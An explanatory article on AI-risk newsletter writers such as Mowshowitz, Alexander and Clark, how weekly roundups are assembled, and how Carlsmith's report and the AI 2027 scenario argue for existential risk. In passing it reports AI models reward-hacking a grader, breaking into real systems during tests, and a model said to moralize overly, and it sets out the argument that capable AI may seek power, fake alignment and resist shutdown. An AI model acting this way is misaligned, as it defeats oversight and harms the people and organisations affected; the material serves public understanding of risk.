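# Rationalist-adjacent newsletters and independent writers on AI risk

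## The writers and where they came from

Since the early 2020s, a loose group of newsletter writers and essayists has explained the risks of artificial intelligence to software engineers, investors, AI company employees and government policy staff. They read the technical papers, company documents and long arguments that most of these people have no time for, and turn them into news summaries, commentary, forecasts and essays. Most publish on Substack, a platform that emails each post to subscribers. Some make a living from their writing, others also do research, and at least two hold senior jobs at the companies they write about. It is unclear whether they have introduced the subject to new people or have mostly written for a subculture that already cared about it.

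Many of these writers come from the rationalist community, which formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and focuses on better reasoning and risks from AI. The writers and readers who moved from LessWrong to their own blogs, newsletters and social media are known as the rationalist diaspora. Effective altruism (EA) is a related movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety.

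These people worry most about existential risk (x-risk), meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They connect it to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system that pursued something else might be impossible to stop. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A lab usually publishes a system card, also called a model card, with a new model, reporting the model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. System cards are long and technical, so a writer who reads one closely and explains it is useful.

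### How the form arose

LessWrong began in 2009 as a forum for essays, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped that people who learned to reason well would take the danger from AI seriously. Scott Alexander, a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist who also posted on LessWrong, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and drew a wider audience. He took it down in 2020, when he learned that a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name, and started its successor, Astral Codex Ten, on Substack in January 2021.

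When they moved to newsletters, writers kept the forums' habits of writing at length and telling readers how sure they are. Scott Alexander heads some posts with an "epistemic status", a note on his confidence in what follows. Zvi Mowshowitz, the most prolific of the group, says he tries to signal how much he trusts the source behind each item. Substack added email delivery and a simple way to take payments. Mowshowitz still keeps a copy of his blog on WordPress, the older blogging software, but treats the Substack version as the main one.

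OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI news soon came faster than most people could follow. Mowshowitz's weekly updates reached *AI #197* in December 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he published one every week, the first appeared around the beginning of March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT. His blog previously covered many other subjects, and he still occasionally posts on housing, fertility, education and games, but he describes it as primarily a blog about AI.

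That shows writers responding to a large volume of news, but there is less evidence that readers were asking for the service. In *38.4*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2025) interviewed Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, about why newspapers covered the field so poorly. They discussed AI journalism's small resources and the gap between what journalists and AI researchers believe about the technology's future. Hashim is not a neutral source, since his publication is meant to fill that gap, but researchers also commonly complained about press coverage.

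### Three routes into the subject

Some of the writers came to AI risk through the rationalist community. Others work at research bodies such as Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. The rest came to the subject from journalism, software, podcasting or policy work. The dates in the table are for the most recent post on record.

| Route | Writer or publication | Background | Format | Employer or funder | Stance on AI risk |
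|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Zvi Mowshowitz, *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Professional card player, trader, company founder | Weekly roundup, essays | Self-employed, with reader subscriptions (December 2026) | Treats existential risk as real and urgent |
| Community | Scott Alexander, *Astral Codex Ten* | Psychiatrist | Essays; co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Self-employed, with reader subscriptions | Presses for more safety research |
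| Community | Kelsey Piper | Reporter at Vox | Reported articles, opinion | The Argument, a political magazine (June 2026) | Takes catastrophic risk seriously |
| Research body | AI Futures Project | Non-profit under Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Forecasts, scenarios | The project itself | Urges preparation for human-level AI; warns of loss of control |
| Research body | Redwood Research blog | Safety research group under Buck Shlegeris | Technical posts | Redwood Research | Studies catastrophic risks and ways to reduce them |
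| Research body | Forethought | Research non-profit | Research essays, podcast | Forethought | Worries about AI takeover and about people using AI to seize power |
| Research body | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher, formerly at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | Long essays | Anthropic (late 2025) | Argues that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe |
| Research body | Center for AI Safety newsletter | Research and advocacy non-profit | News digest | The center itself | Ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
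| Elsewhere | Jack Clark, *Import AI* | Technology journalist | Digest of research papers, with commentary | Anthropic (November 2026) | Holds that extinction remains possible |
| Elsewhere | Shakeel Hashim, *Transformer* | Journalist, then EA communications | Weekly briefing, reporting | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (October 2026) | Sees possible society-wide risks; favours regulation |
| Elsewhere | Steve Newman, *Second Thoughts* | Software entrepreneur | Explanatory essays | Golden Gate Institute for AI (2025) | Takes the risk seriously; cautious about the fastest forecasts |
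| Elsewhere | Dwarkesh Patel | Podcaster | Long interviews, essays | Self-employed | Tests the arguments on guests from several camps |
| Elsewhere | Dean Ball, *Hyperdimensional* | Think-tank researcher, White House adviser | Policy essays | OpenAI (October 2026) | Expects upheaval; wary of broad regulation |
| Elsewhere | Anton Leicht, *Threading the Needle* | Policy researcher | Policy essays | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (September 2026) | Writes on the politics of advanced AI more than on extinction |

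The community's own writers did not train as AI researchers. Mowshowitz won international tournaments in the card game Magic: The Gathering, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company that closed in 2015. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches the community's methods of reasoning. He now calls himself a journalist and gives sources more leeway than a newspaper would. They may put a remark off the record after making it, if he has not yet published it.

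Piper has gone furthest into ordinary newsrooms. She wrote for Future Perfect, the section of Vox that covers global problems through ideas close to effective altruism, and then moved to The Argument, a new outlet founded by Jerusalem Demsas, whom she knew from Vox, as she explains in McKenzie's *Prestige media, new media, and the US government, with Kelsey Piper*. According to The Argument's *The Team*, she covers AI, technology, science and politics from Oakland. The outlet aims to make the case for liberalism, and its columnists write mostly about economics, family and government. People who subscribe for those subjects will also come across her articles on AI, without having to seek out a newsletter on AI risk.

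The research organizations publish newsletters as a by-product of their research. Redwood's researchers work on techniques for keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm, and their blog lets people outside the field follow along. Carlsmith fits the category of independent writer less well than he once did. He wrote his best-known essays while at Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work, and his later ones after joining Anthropic, a frontier lab.

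Hashim was not entirely an outsider either. He had worked as a journalist and editor at The Economist and elsewhere, but he had also been head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. At the launch, *Introducing Transformer* said that AI was a very big deal and needed regulation, and listed his conflicts of interest. Transformer started as a weekly email written mostly by Hashim. *Welcome to Transformer 2.0* announced that it was becoming a newsroom, and by October 2026 it had six staff, including a policy reporter who concentrates on Washington.

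Newman, Patel and Leicht have weaker institutional ties to the community. Newman co-founded the start-up whose word processor became Google Docs, and came to AI as an engineer trying to find out what was true. Patel built an audience with carefully prepared interviews of scientists, historians and company heads. Leicht studies the geopolitics and political economy of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, according to Asterisk's *Contributors*.

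### Who counts as rationalist-adjacent

A writer is rationalist-adjacent if they share readers, sources or ideas with the rationalist community, whether or not they belong to it. Taken literally, this definition includes nearly everyone, because people who follow AI closely read widely and outlets publish and recommend a mix of writers. Appearing in the same magazine or list therefore proves little more than acquaintance. Asterisk, a magazine popular with rationalists and effective altruists, has published both Leicht and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who disagrees with most of the writers in the table. Forethought's page of recommended newsletters lists the AI Futures Project, Redwood, Carlsmith, Transformer and Patel alongside SemiAnalysis, which covers the semiconductor business.

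Shared ideas are a better guide, especially the idea that people can assign probabilities to events that have never happened, including an AI catastrophe. Zack Davis, a blogger from inside the community, tried to explain this in August 2025 to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the rationalists. Davis argued that people can do this just as a forecaster gives a probability of rain, then check over time whose predictions are more accurate. He thought this way of thinking explained why Yudkowsky's ideas caught on among technical people in Silicon Valley when Ray Kurzweil's more visionary futurism did not.

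Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject this step. The essays they list as their most important in *The newsletter at a glance* include one from 2024 arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread through society without a sudden break. They share readers, and probably sources, with Mowshowitz, but calling them rationalist-adjacent would make the term meaningless.

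The useful question is whether a writer treats AI catastrophe as a possibility that should affect decisions now and whose likelihood is open to argument. Writers need not agree on how likely it is. Davis pointed out to Metz that many people in the community doubted the fast forecasts. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected language models to level off before a different design overtook them. Jessica Taylor had written in 2019 that people had incentives to invent reasons for thinking human-level AI was near.

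Jack Clark easily passes this test, yet many people would hesitate to put him in the group. He was a technology reporter at The Register and Bloomberg (Gillespie, *Anthropic Co-Founder*, 2026), and neither job was connected to LessWrong. He left journalism for OpenAI in 2016, where he began in communications and rose to policy director (Expansión, *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo*, 2026). He later co-founded Anthropic. In 2026 he became its head of public benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank of about 30 people (The Decoder, *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*).

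Clark's views on risk would fit in on LessWrong. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, drawing on the Guardian's account, reported that in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 he put the chance that the technology kills everyone on Earth above zero and thought it important to say plainly that the danger had not gone away. He would have liked humanity to slow down, but did not expect it to. The objection to Clark is his financial interest in Anthropic, which Donald Trump's White House has accused of spreading fear to win rules that would strengthen its own position. If that were right, *Import AI* would be closer to corporate advocacy than to independent writing. But the accusation does not settle where his ideas come from, since he could believe in the danger and also profit when others believe in it. Readers have reason to discount his views on policy somewhat while still counting him as rationalist-adjacent.

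Dean Ball is harder to classify. His career ran through free-market and conservative institutions. WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) lists the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and a project at George Mason University. In 2025 he advised the Trump White House, and in *Biography* he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of its AI Action Plan, a programme for speeding up American AI. According to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, he supports some safeguards, including ones for children and national security, but has warned against rules that would slow innovation or protect the largest companies. Safety-minded newsletters often argue against him on regulation.

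Ball also takes part in their conversation. He advises METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which Newman co-founded. Mowshowitz featured his thoughts on AI and children in *AI #153*. Ball doesn't think AI is an ordinary technology, either. "A lot of crazy and destabilizing shit might go down," he told the reporter in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026), published the day after he announced his new job. By October he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures and was lecturing at Harvard against what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans in running society. He argued that people in AI accept that outcome because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That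 AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Ball therefore shares the premise that AI may soon surpass people but rejects many of the policies that others draw from it. His ideas place him at the edge of the group, though he would be outside it if membership depended on political allegiance. The group's apparent reach depends on whether he and Clark are included. If both count, one rationalist-adjacent writer has worked in the White House and two hold senior posts at rival labs, but without them the group looks much more like a circle of old friends who write newsletters.

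Few writers have an incentive to claim the label. Metz told Davis he could "recognize what someone is going to do based on their proximity to that ideology". Davis agreed that the word describes a real cluster of people but wished he had asked which traits Metz meant. In politics the association can be a liability. Mowshowitz, who is a party to the dispute, complained in *AI #189* in October 2026 that opponents were attacking anyone with a connection to AI safety, and that effective altruism was their main target. Outsiders have scrutinized the connections too. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* examined the Tarbell Center, Transformer's parent, which places young reporters at outlets such as Time and Bloomberg, but also reported that those fellows have complete editorial independence. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ACX Grants, the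 programme that Scott Alexander runs for his readers, among Tarbell's past funders.

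## How a weekly AI roundup is made

Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundup collects many news items, with excerpts and his comments. *AI #153*, from late January 2026, is fairly typical. It has about 73,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 words at six characters per word, and would take most people close to an hour to read. Some of its 27 sections contain one link and a sentence about it, while others run for pages.

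The first twelve sections cover AI products, their social effects, job openings and new launches. They contain 25 quotations, by a hand count that treats each passage under a speaker's name as one quotation even where Mowshowitz interrupts it. The quotations come from 19 people or accounts and, judging by the handles, replies and casual style, all are posts on X. Four people supply nine of the 25: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

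Mowshowitz paraphrases the rest. About ten items are launches, upgrades or job openings, mostly from AI companies. He spends three sentences on a research paper about whether language models share human biases in economic decisions. OpenAI's safety framework appears only because Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, quoted it in a post. Mowshowitz doesn't name a newspaper in any of the twelve sections.

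Other issues use more journalism. *AI #183*, from late August, has long excerpts from a Time cover story about OpenAI and shorter ones from the Wall Street Journal and Semafor. But some of its reporting was second-hand. Mowshowitz gave a lot of space to Bill Gates's new alarm about AI, and he took Gates's remarks to the New York Times from a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had picked out the lines he thought mattered. The newspaper, Wildeford and Mowshowitz had each cut the interview before subscribers read it.

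X suits a fast writer because AI company staff and researchers often post there first. Relying on it also means that people who don't post there are much less likely to appear in the roundup, however much they know. Mowshowitz sometimes asks people directly. For *AI #191*, in October, he asked Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks openly released models, why the main Chinese labs had put out no major ones for almost four weeks. Lambert mentioned limits on computing power and possible safety talks between the labs and their government, but admitted he had no good answer.

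### The order of the sections

The sections appear in much the same order every week. The table compares *AI #153* with Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), published ten months later in Thanksgiving week. The groupings are approximate because the titles change and some sections would fit in two groups.

| Part of the post | Sections in *AI #153* | Sections in *AI #196* |
|---|---|---|
| Using the products: upgrades, benchmarks, choosing a model | 1–5 | 1–6 |
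| Social effects: fakes, hacking, children, jobs | 6–10 | 7–9 |
| Job openings, launches, other news | 11–13 | 10–11 |
| Business and predictions | 14–19 | 12–14 |
| Government, regulation, chips | 20–22 | 15–19 |
| Interviews and podcasts | 23 | 20 |
| Arguments about AI, industry disputes | 24 | 21–25 |
| Alignment, the treatment of AI models, existential risk | 25–26 | 26–30 |
| Jokes | 27 | 31 |

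Mowshowitz deliberately starts the roundup with "mundane utility", his name for the everyday usefulness of language models. He says he hopes readers will also stay for catastrophic and existential risk, which he thinks is important, but he encourages them to read only the parts they find valuable.

This could work through trust. An engineer can test the advice about coding tools that afternoon. If it holds up, she has some reason to listen to the same writer on alignment, where she can't check the claims. The inference is weak, because good judgment about software doesn't guarantee good judgment about the far future, but people often make it.

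The early sections also cover subjects that belong to later ones. "Choose Your Fighter" is about which AI model to use, and in *AI #153* it opens with complaints about Google's Gemini app. Then Habryka says that Claude, Anthropic's model, moralizes at him so often that he has mostly stopped using it. Someone asks whether Claude might want that outcome. By the end of the exchange, Habryka is arguing that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, is partly an attempt to make Claude a sovereign that will run the future. Mowshowitz replies that he has used Claude as his main model for a while and has never had the problem. A central dispute about alignment therefore appears in the fifth section, twenty sections before the one with "alignment" in its title.

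Mowshowitz takes a similar approach to a product announcement in the seventh section. Altman said that OpenAI would soon release several coding tools and that its models were about to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the warning but questioned its long-term plan, which was mainly to help defenders patch their software faster than attackers could exploit it. He said things would be difficult if that were the only tool available.

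To help readers skip around, Mowshowitz puts the entries he considers unusually important in bold in the table of contents, and *AI #156 Part 2* reminds readers that italics mark the "highly skippable" ones. In *AI #196* he put six of the 31 entries in bold and one in italics. Only one of the six is a product section, on a new Gemini model. Two cover politics and the return of Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. The other three are among the last six entries: Anthropic's retirement of old Claude models, a research group's cooperative approach to alignment, and people who worry that AI will kill everyone. Someone who reads only the bold entries therefore gets a much larger share of material on risk than someone who starts at the top and stops halfway.

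He also gives readers plain warnings. In *AI #193* (2026), he described his post on a revision of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour as for diehards only.

The product-first order applies only from the table of contents onward. Each issue opens with an introduction, which in recent issues has contained the most alarming material. Mowshowitz began *AI #197* with a joint warning from American security agencies about advances in breaking encryption. A few paragraphs later, he argued that nobody has a good plan for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), even one that does what people want, and that it would be kind of insane to keep trying to build one. All of this comes before the first product tip. Regular subscribers may like this order, but it does not ease newcomers into the subject of catastrophic risk.

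### What the weekly post leaves out

The roundup is also less complete than its length suggests, because Mowshowitz moves the biggest stories into posts of their own. In January he moved all coverage of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, out of the weekly. *AI #151* explains that the two tools had made up a large portion of the news for weeks. His archive for 9 to 24 April 2026 lists twelve posts, and only two are numbered weeklies. Six others make up two three-part reviews of new Anthropic models, and another analyzes a podcast interview.

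Someone who reads only the weekly therefore gets a sentence and a link for the largest events, but a full excerpt with commentary for minor ones. *AI #196* covers the main stories from his vacation briefly in its introduction. He noted that the rest still made an unusually large weekly post.

Splitting up the work has not solved the problem of volume. Mowshowitz put off several topics in *AI #153*, and a month later he split *AI #156* in two and still listed five subjects that would have to wait. In October he postponed covering Anthropic's consultations with religious leaders, including on the Pope's encyclical, for what he called "triage reasons". At six characters to a word, *AI #170* is about 14,000 words long and *AI #183* about 17,000, so the weekly has not become shorter as he has moved subjects out of it. These are too few issues to prove that it is growing, though.

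An editor would presumably cut much of the roundup, but its length helps readers who want to find the one item in a hundred that matters to their job. They can't know in advance which item it will be, and the section headings let them skip the rest.

### One item, from X to the reader

The "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" section of *AI #153* includes an announcement from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Alex Cui said on its behalf that over 50 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI research conferences, contained hallucinations, things that a language model had made up. He was appalled that authors at Google DeepMind, Meta, MIT and Cambridge hadn't noticed, and that the papers had passed peer review.

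Mowshowitz quoted the post in two parts and responded to each. He saw no reason researchers at an AI company shouldn't use AI, and he joked that anyone surprised by the failure of peer review must never have encountered it.

Mowshowitz then noted that NeurIPS had accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, so 50 bad ones would be about 1% of those accepted. He asked Claude how common other faults are. Claude estimated that 20% to 50% of results would fail to reproduce, that 10% of papers at top venues have errors serious enough for a careful reader to notice, and that perhaps 3% deserve retraction. Compared with those estimates, he found 1% neither terribly surprising nor worrying. He agreed with another commentator that anyone who can't accept this much sloppiness shouldn't hold conferences of this size. He also reported Allen Roush's objection that several of the supposedly invented citations were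 real but wrongly formatted, and Cui's reply that GPTZero had filtered out such cases.

The roundup is most useful in cases like this, where readers learn much more from it than from Cui's post. Cui gave a shocking number without a denominator, and Mowshowitz added the denominator, a comparison and a dissenting view in a few short paragraphs.

The item also leaves out how GPTZero identified the hallucinations and how many papers it checked. If GPTZero checked only some of the 5,290, the true rate is above 1%. The item omits that GPTZero makes money when people worry about undetected AI text. Mowshowitz doesn't resolve the contradiction between Roush and Cui, although looking up a few of the citations might have done so.

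The comparison is also weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz openly says the percentages are Claude's, but a language model's unsourced estimate is an odd basis for judging a story about language models making things up. The faults also differ in kind. Careful researchers often publish results that later fail to reproduce, but an invented reference means that none of the authors looked up the work they were citing, which casts doubt on the rest of the paper. Mowshowitz's verdict seems too relaxed for that reason, though he gives readers enough information to disagree with him.

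Mowshowitz has used Claude this way elsewhere. When Google DeepMind's system solved nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, the economist Robin Hanson asked what the average solution was worth to society. In *AI #170*, Mowshowitz called this the wrong question, then reported Claude's guess of roughly $1 million to $10 million each.

Mowshowitz treats longer arguments more carefully. In *AI #153*, he listed and numbered the six main points of Dean Ball's piece on children and AI and put 23 comments of his own underneath. He questioned Ball's contrast between creative AI and passive social media, doubted that the First Amendment would stop most limits on children's use of chatbots, and accepted that a determined teenager would find a way around any law. Readers can see which claim each reply answers, but they get Ball's headings without most of his reasoning, so they rely on Mowshowitz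 to represent him fairly.

### Four other designs

Scott Alexander's links posts devote a smaller share of their items to AI and cover a much wider range of subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2026* (2026) is a numbered list of things he found interesting, mostly a paragraph each. The first eight include Jeremy Bentham's cookbook for prisoners, a defence of American suburbs and the origins of polyamory. Three of the eight are about AI, covering art, the translation of poetry and Claude's claim to appreciate *Finnegans Wake*. None of the three is an argument about risk. The closest is a remark that the future will be beautiful "if we make it", an allusion to risk that most regular readers will understand but a new reader might miss. Links posts like this are a poor way to follow AI, but they expose people who came for other subjects to it.

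Jack Clark's *Import AI* mainly covers research and has far fewer items. The titles of issues 437 and 457 each name three subjects. An item has a headline, a one-line comment, a summary of several paragraphs with quotations, and usually a passage on why Clark thinks it matters. *Import AI 457* opens with an investigation of a computer virus more than twenty years old. The virus quietly altered the results of high-precision calculation software, probably used in weapons programmes, and tried to spread across a facility so that every machine would give the same wrong answer.

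Clark doesn't need to save risk for a later section, because he can pick papers about it. In *Import AI 437*, he summarized a paper in which Facebook researchers warned that self-improving AI would be dangerous and proposed that humans and machines develop superintelligence together. In one line, he called this a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. A reader learns what the researchers proposed and what Clark thinks of it without reading twenty reactions from X. The drawback is that Clark alone chooses the papers, and here he, an Anthropic co-founder, was judging a competitor's research. He also sometimes drops the format, as in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), where he printed his Oxford lecture and a short story about AI progress going well.

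The Center for AI Safety writes its newsletter for people with no technical background. It is short, explains the news in ordinary language, and leaves out the quarrels between insiders that take up so much of Mowshowitz's post. A specialist would probably find it lacking in detail.

Transformer's weekly briefing is written for readers with little time. It begins with three one-sentence items under "Need to know", followed by one "big story". The choice of items suits people who work in or around government. In April, *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* led with the debate over safety rhetoric after attacks on Altman's house, new money for AI-related political action committees, and the role of Britain's AI Security Institute in a $675 million investment fund. In July, the three items in *The AI slowdown is coming* covered Anthropic's admission that Claude had broken into the real systems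 of three organizations during tests, a Senate committee, and a forthcoming White House framework. The main article then argued that a slowdown in AI development looked imminent. That issue put risk at the top, as news, without leading up to it.

The difference is clearest when both publications cover the same event. In late August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Transformer's *Think people hate AI now?* gave the reports one sentence, which described the agents as collaborating as a "collective", and its main story was about why the public hates data centers. Mowshowitz called the reports a doozy and said he had only begun to work through them and would start his coverage the next day. Transformer would have been more useful to a congressional aide who needed to know quickly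 what had happened, and Mowshowitz's later coverage to someone who worked on containing AI agents.

### Thin evidence and private language

Mowshowitz sometimes reaches quick verdicts on very little evidence. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October, the company claimed it was the world's best for personal and professional agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz quoted two early users who rated it highly, one of whom put it in the top tier with Anthropic's best model. He also quoted Kelsey Piper, who found it markedly worse at research and writing. His own request for reactions drew two replies overnight, one of which only asked for the safety report. He concluded that Meta was still solidly behind and that its claims were clearly false.

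Mowshowitz may well have been right. People usually rush to post about an impressive model, so silence is some evidence that a model isn't impressive. But this was one night of silence among his followers, and two of the three users he quoted disagreed with his conclusion.

Mowshowitz can also be more certain than his source. *AI #156 Part 2* quotes an employment lawyer who says that workplace complaints, once the length of an email, now run to about 30 pages, and that she suspects AI is the reason. Mowshowitz replies that AI is definitely the reason. His guess is probably right, but the lawyer was less certain even though she had seen the complaints.

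The format sometimes also brings careful work to more readers. Google claimed that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Narayanan and Kapoor investigated, and Mowshowitz reported in one sentence of *AI #170* that they had found the claim to be mostly publicity with some truth to it, since the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and Google had withheld important data. The two disagree with him about existential risk, so his citing them is some evidence that he doesn't choose sources by their side in that debate.

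Newcomers will have more trouble with the language, and most people who came for advice on spreadsheets won't look up the terms they don't know. In the argument about Claude in *AI #153*, Habryka calls Claude the least "corrigible" model, and another participant says Claude may influence him only in ways compatible with his "CEV". Mowshowitz explains neither term. A corrigible AI lets its developers correct it or shut it down. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In *AI #183*, Mowshowitz says Gates is not "ASI pilled", meaning that Gates hasn't taken in how capable a superintelligent AI would be.

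The section titles are mostly running jokes. "A Young Lady's Illustrated Primer", for example, covers education and takes its name from a book in a Neal Stephenson novel. Each entry in the table of contents has a short gloss, but this is often a joke too. In *AI #153*, the gloss for "Don't Be All Thumbs" is advice to choose the better thing over the worse thing, which doesn't indicate the section's subject. The titles help regular readers find their favourite sections but do little for anyone else, which is a weakness because the format depends on strangers reading to the end.

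### Errors and corrections

Mowshowitz says he cannot fully check everything because he has to work quickly, verification is costly, and he has chosen to keep the newsletter free. He either flags the shakiest items or holds them back. In *AI #153*, for instance, he tells readers that a report of Disney planning to use deepfakes of Luke Skywalker was fake. He expects some errors to get through and isn't sure whether he makes too many or too few.

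He handles quotations more loosely than a newspaper does. He fixes typos and capital letters, moves paragraph breaks, shortens passages and sometimes turns prose into a numbered list. He marks condensed passages with an ellipsis and paraphrases with brackets, but typically leaves the other changes unmarked. He advises readers to check the original when the wording matters, as it does when they reuse a quotation from his post in a memo or an article.

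Alexander says at the top of his October links post that he hasn't independently verified each link, and that commenters on average find evidence against two or three per post. He corrects these as he sees them and highlights the important corrections later. The figure covers only the mistakes that someone caught, so the true total could be higher. It also depends on having many knowledgeable and argumentative commenters, which most newsletters lack.

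Alexander checks some claims himself. He linked to a blogger who argued that only 18% of marriages are not miserable, then found that the blogger had counted everyone who called their marriage "pretty happy" as miserable and had disclosed this only in the footnotes. Alexander read the same survey as showing that 61% of people call their marriage "very happy", so the 18% figure was wrong even by the blogger's definition. Claude flagged many other mistakes. Alexander double-checked one of them and told readers which part he had confirmed.

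Mowshowitz fixes errors in the online version, but subscribers who read the post in their inbox never see the change because the email has already gone out. He can correct important mistakes in a later post, as he did in *AI #170* after misreading the Pope's encyclical on AI. He had taken it as a call for laws and regulation, but now believed that the Pope wanted individuals to choose the common good over their own incentives. He put the correction near the top and gave the subject a new section, so subscribers who had seen his original reading were likely to see the correction.

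Small errors may last longer. In the introduction to *AI #197*, a link with the title of a new essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes instead to Mowshowitz's own post about an OpenAI measurement, as does the next link.

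## How essays and scenarios put the risk argument to technical readers

Weekly roundups mostly assume that AI could be dangerous, but essays and scenarios have to argue for it. Although their writers disagree about dates and odds, nearly all of them use the same chain of reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report written at Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful version. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), which Alexander posted in June after someone misinterpreted his views, gives a shorter one. *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, presents the same reasoning as a story.

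### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that AI may soon exceed human ability. Carlsmith notes that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and that its neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most. Computers have none of these limits, so he thinks it very likely that machines could learn and plan much better than people. To argue that this could happen soon, writers rely on how quickly AI has been improving, and sceptics reply that progress may stall. Alexander lists several possible reasons. There is less training data from the most capable people than from ordinary ones, models may need to keep learning on the job in ways they currently can't, and computing power may run short around 2028. The usual answer is that the trends have continued so far and that AI could speed up AI research itself. Alexander calls the size of that speed-up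 one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

The next claim is that training shapes a model's behaviour without guaranteeing its goals. Developers reward the outputs they like instead of programming the behaviour line by line, and the model changes in whatever way earns more reward. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain writes down the principles its model should follow and trains the model on them, but has no way to check what the model has learned. As honesty training continues, the model fabricates fewer results, and the staff can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Engineers will recognise the problem, since most have seen a team or a program hit a target in a way nobody wanted. The scenario also cites a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model hacking its grading system, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning.

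A capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to gain and keep power, including by stopping people from switching it off. It needs no malice to do this. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Most of the dispute is about whether ordinary flaws in training would produce goals that a system would fight for. Alexander presents the sceptics' case that language models have turned out "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting", that they seem to know what humans value, and that developers can use feedback from other AIs to train them to act on those values. Carlsmith adds that pretending to be aligned is a fairly specific behaviour, since the system has to care whether its developers release it, gain something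 from release, and fool people who are looking for this deception.

The usual reply is that heavier training on long, difficult tasks will reward results and gradually erase the model's friendly character, as it does with OpenBrain's models. A model that had only learned to look friendly would also pass many of the tests that a friendly one passes. The worry is fair, but it means that good behaviour is very weak evidence against the argument, and a sceptic can reasonably ask what would count as strong evidence. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might provide some. In the future Alexander thinks most likely, researchers get good enough at this kind of reading to catch models that deceive them, though only after an arms race.

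The argument holds that developers would keep going because they are competing. Carlsmith expects the less responsible ones to use risky systems first and the others to follow so that they don't fall behind. One objection is that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and that smaller accidents would frighten them into caution. Carlsmith does expect a good number of such warnings. Alexander counts only a scare on the scale of September 11 or COVID in March 2020 as a warning, and thinks there is a 50% chance of one before humans lose the ability to stop AI. He suspects that companies and the press would write off a small accident as a bug, and that a very capable system would wait to act until it was sure to succeed.

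Carlsmith sets his threshold for a serious failure at $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and gives only a 40% chance that failures of that size would grow until humanity permanently lost power. He is much more confident that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. People who expect AI systems to run the world well might disagree. He replies that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that humanity should make that choice knowingly.

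### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true, and multiplied the probabilities together. The right-hand column below shows the running product.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
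| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The layout suits engineers because they can change one number and see how the total changes. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build gets a total of about 10%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate above 10% in May 2022. Using low and high figures for all the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

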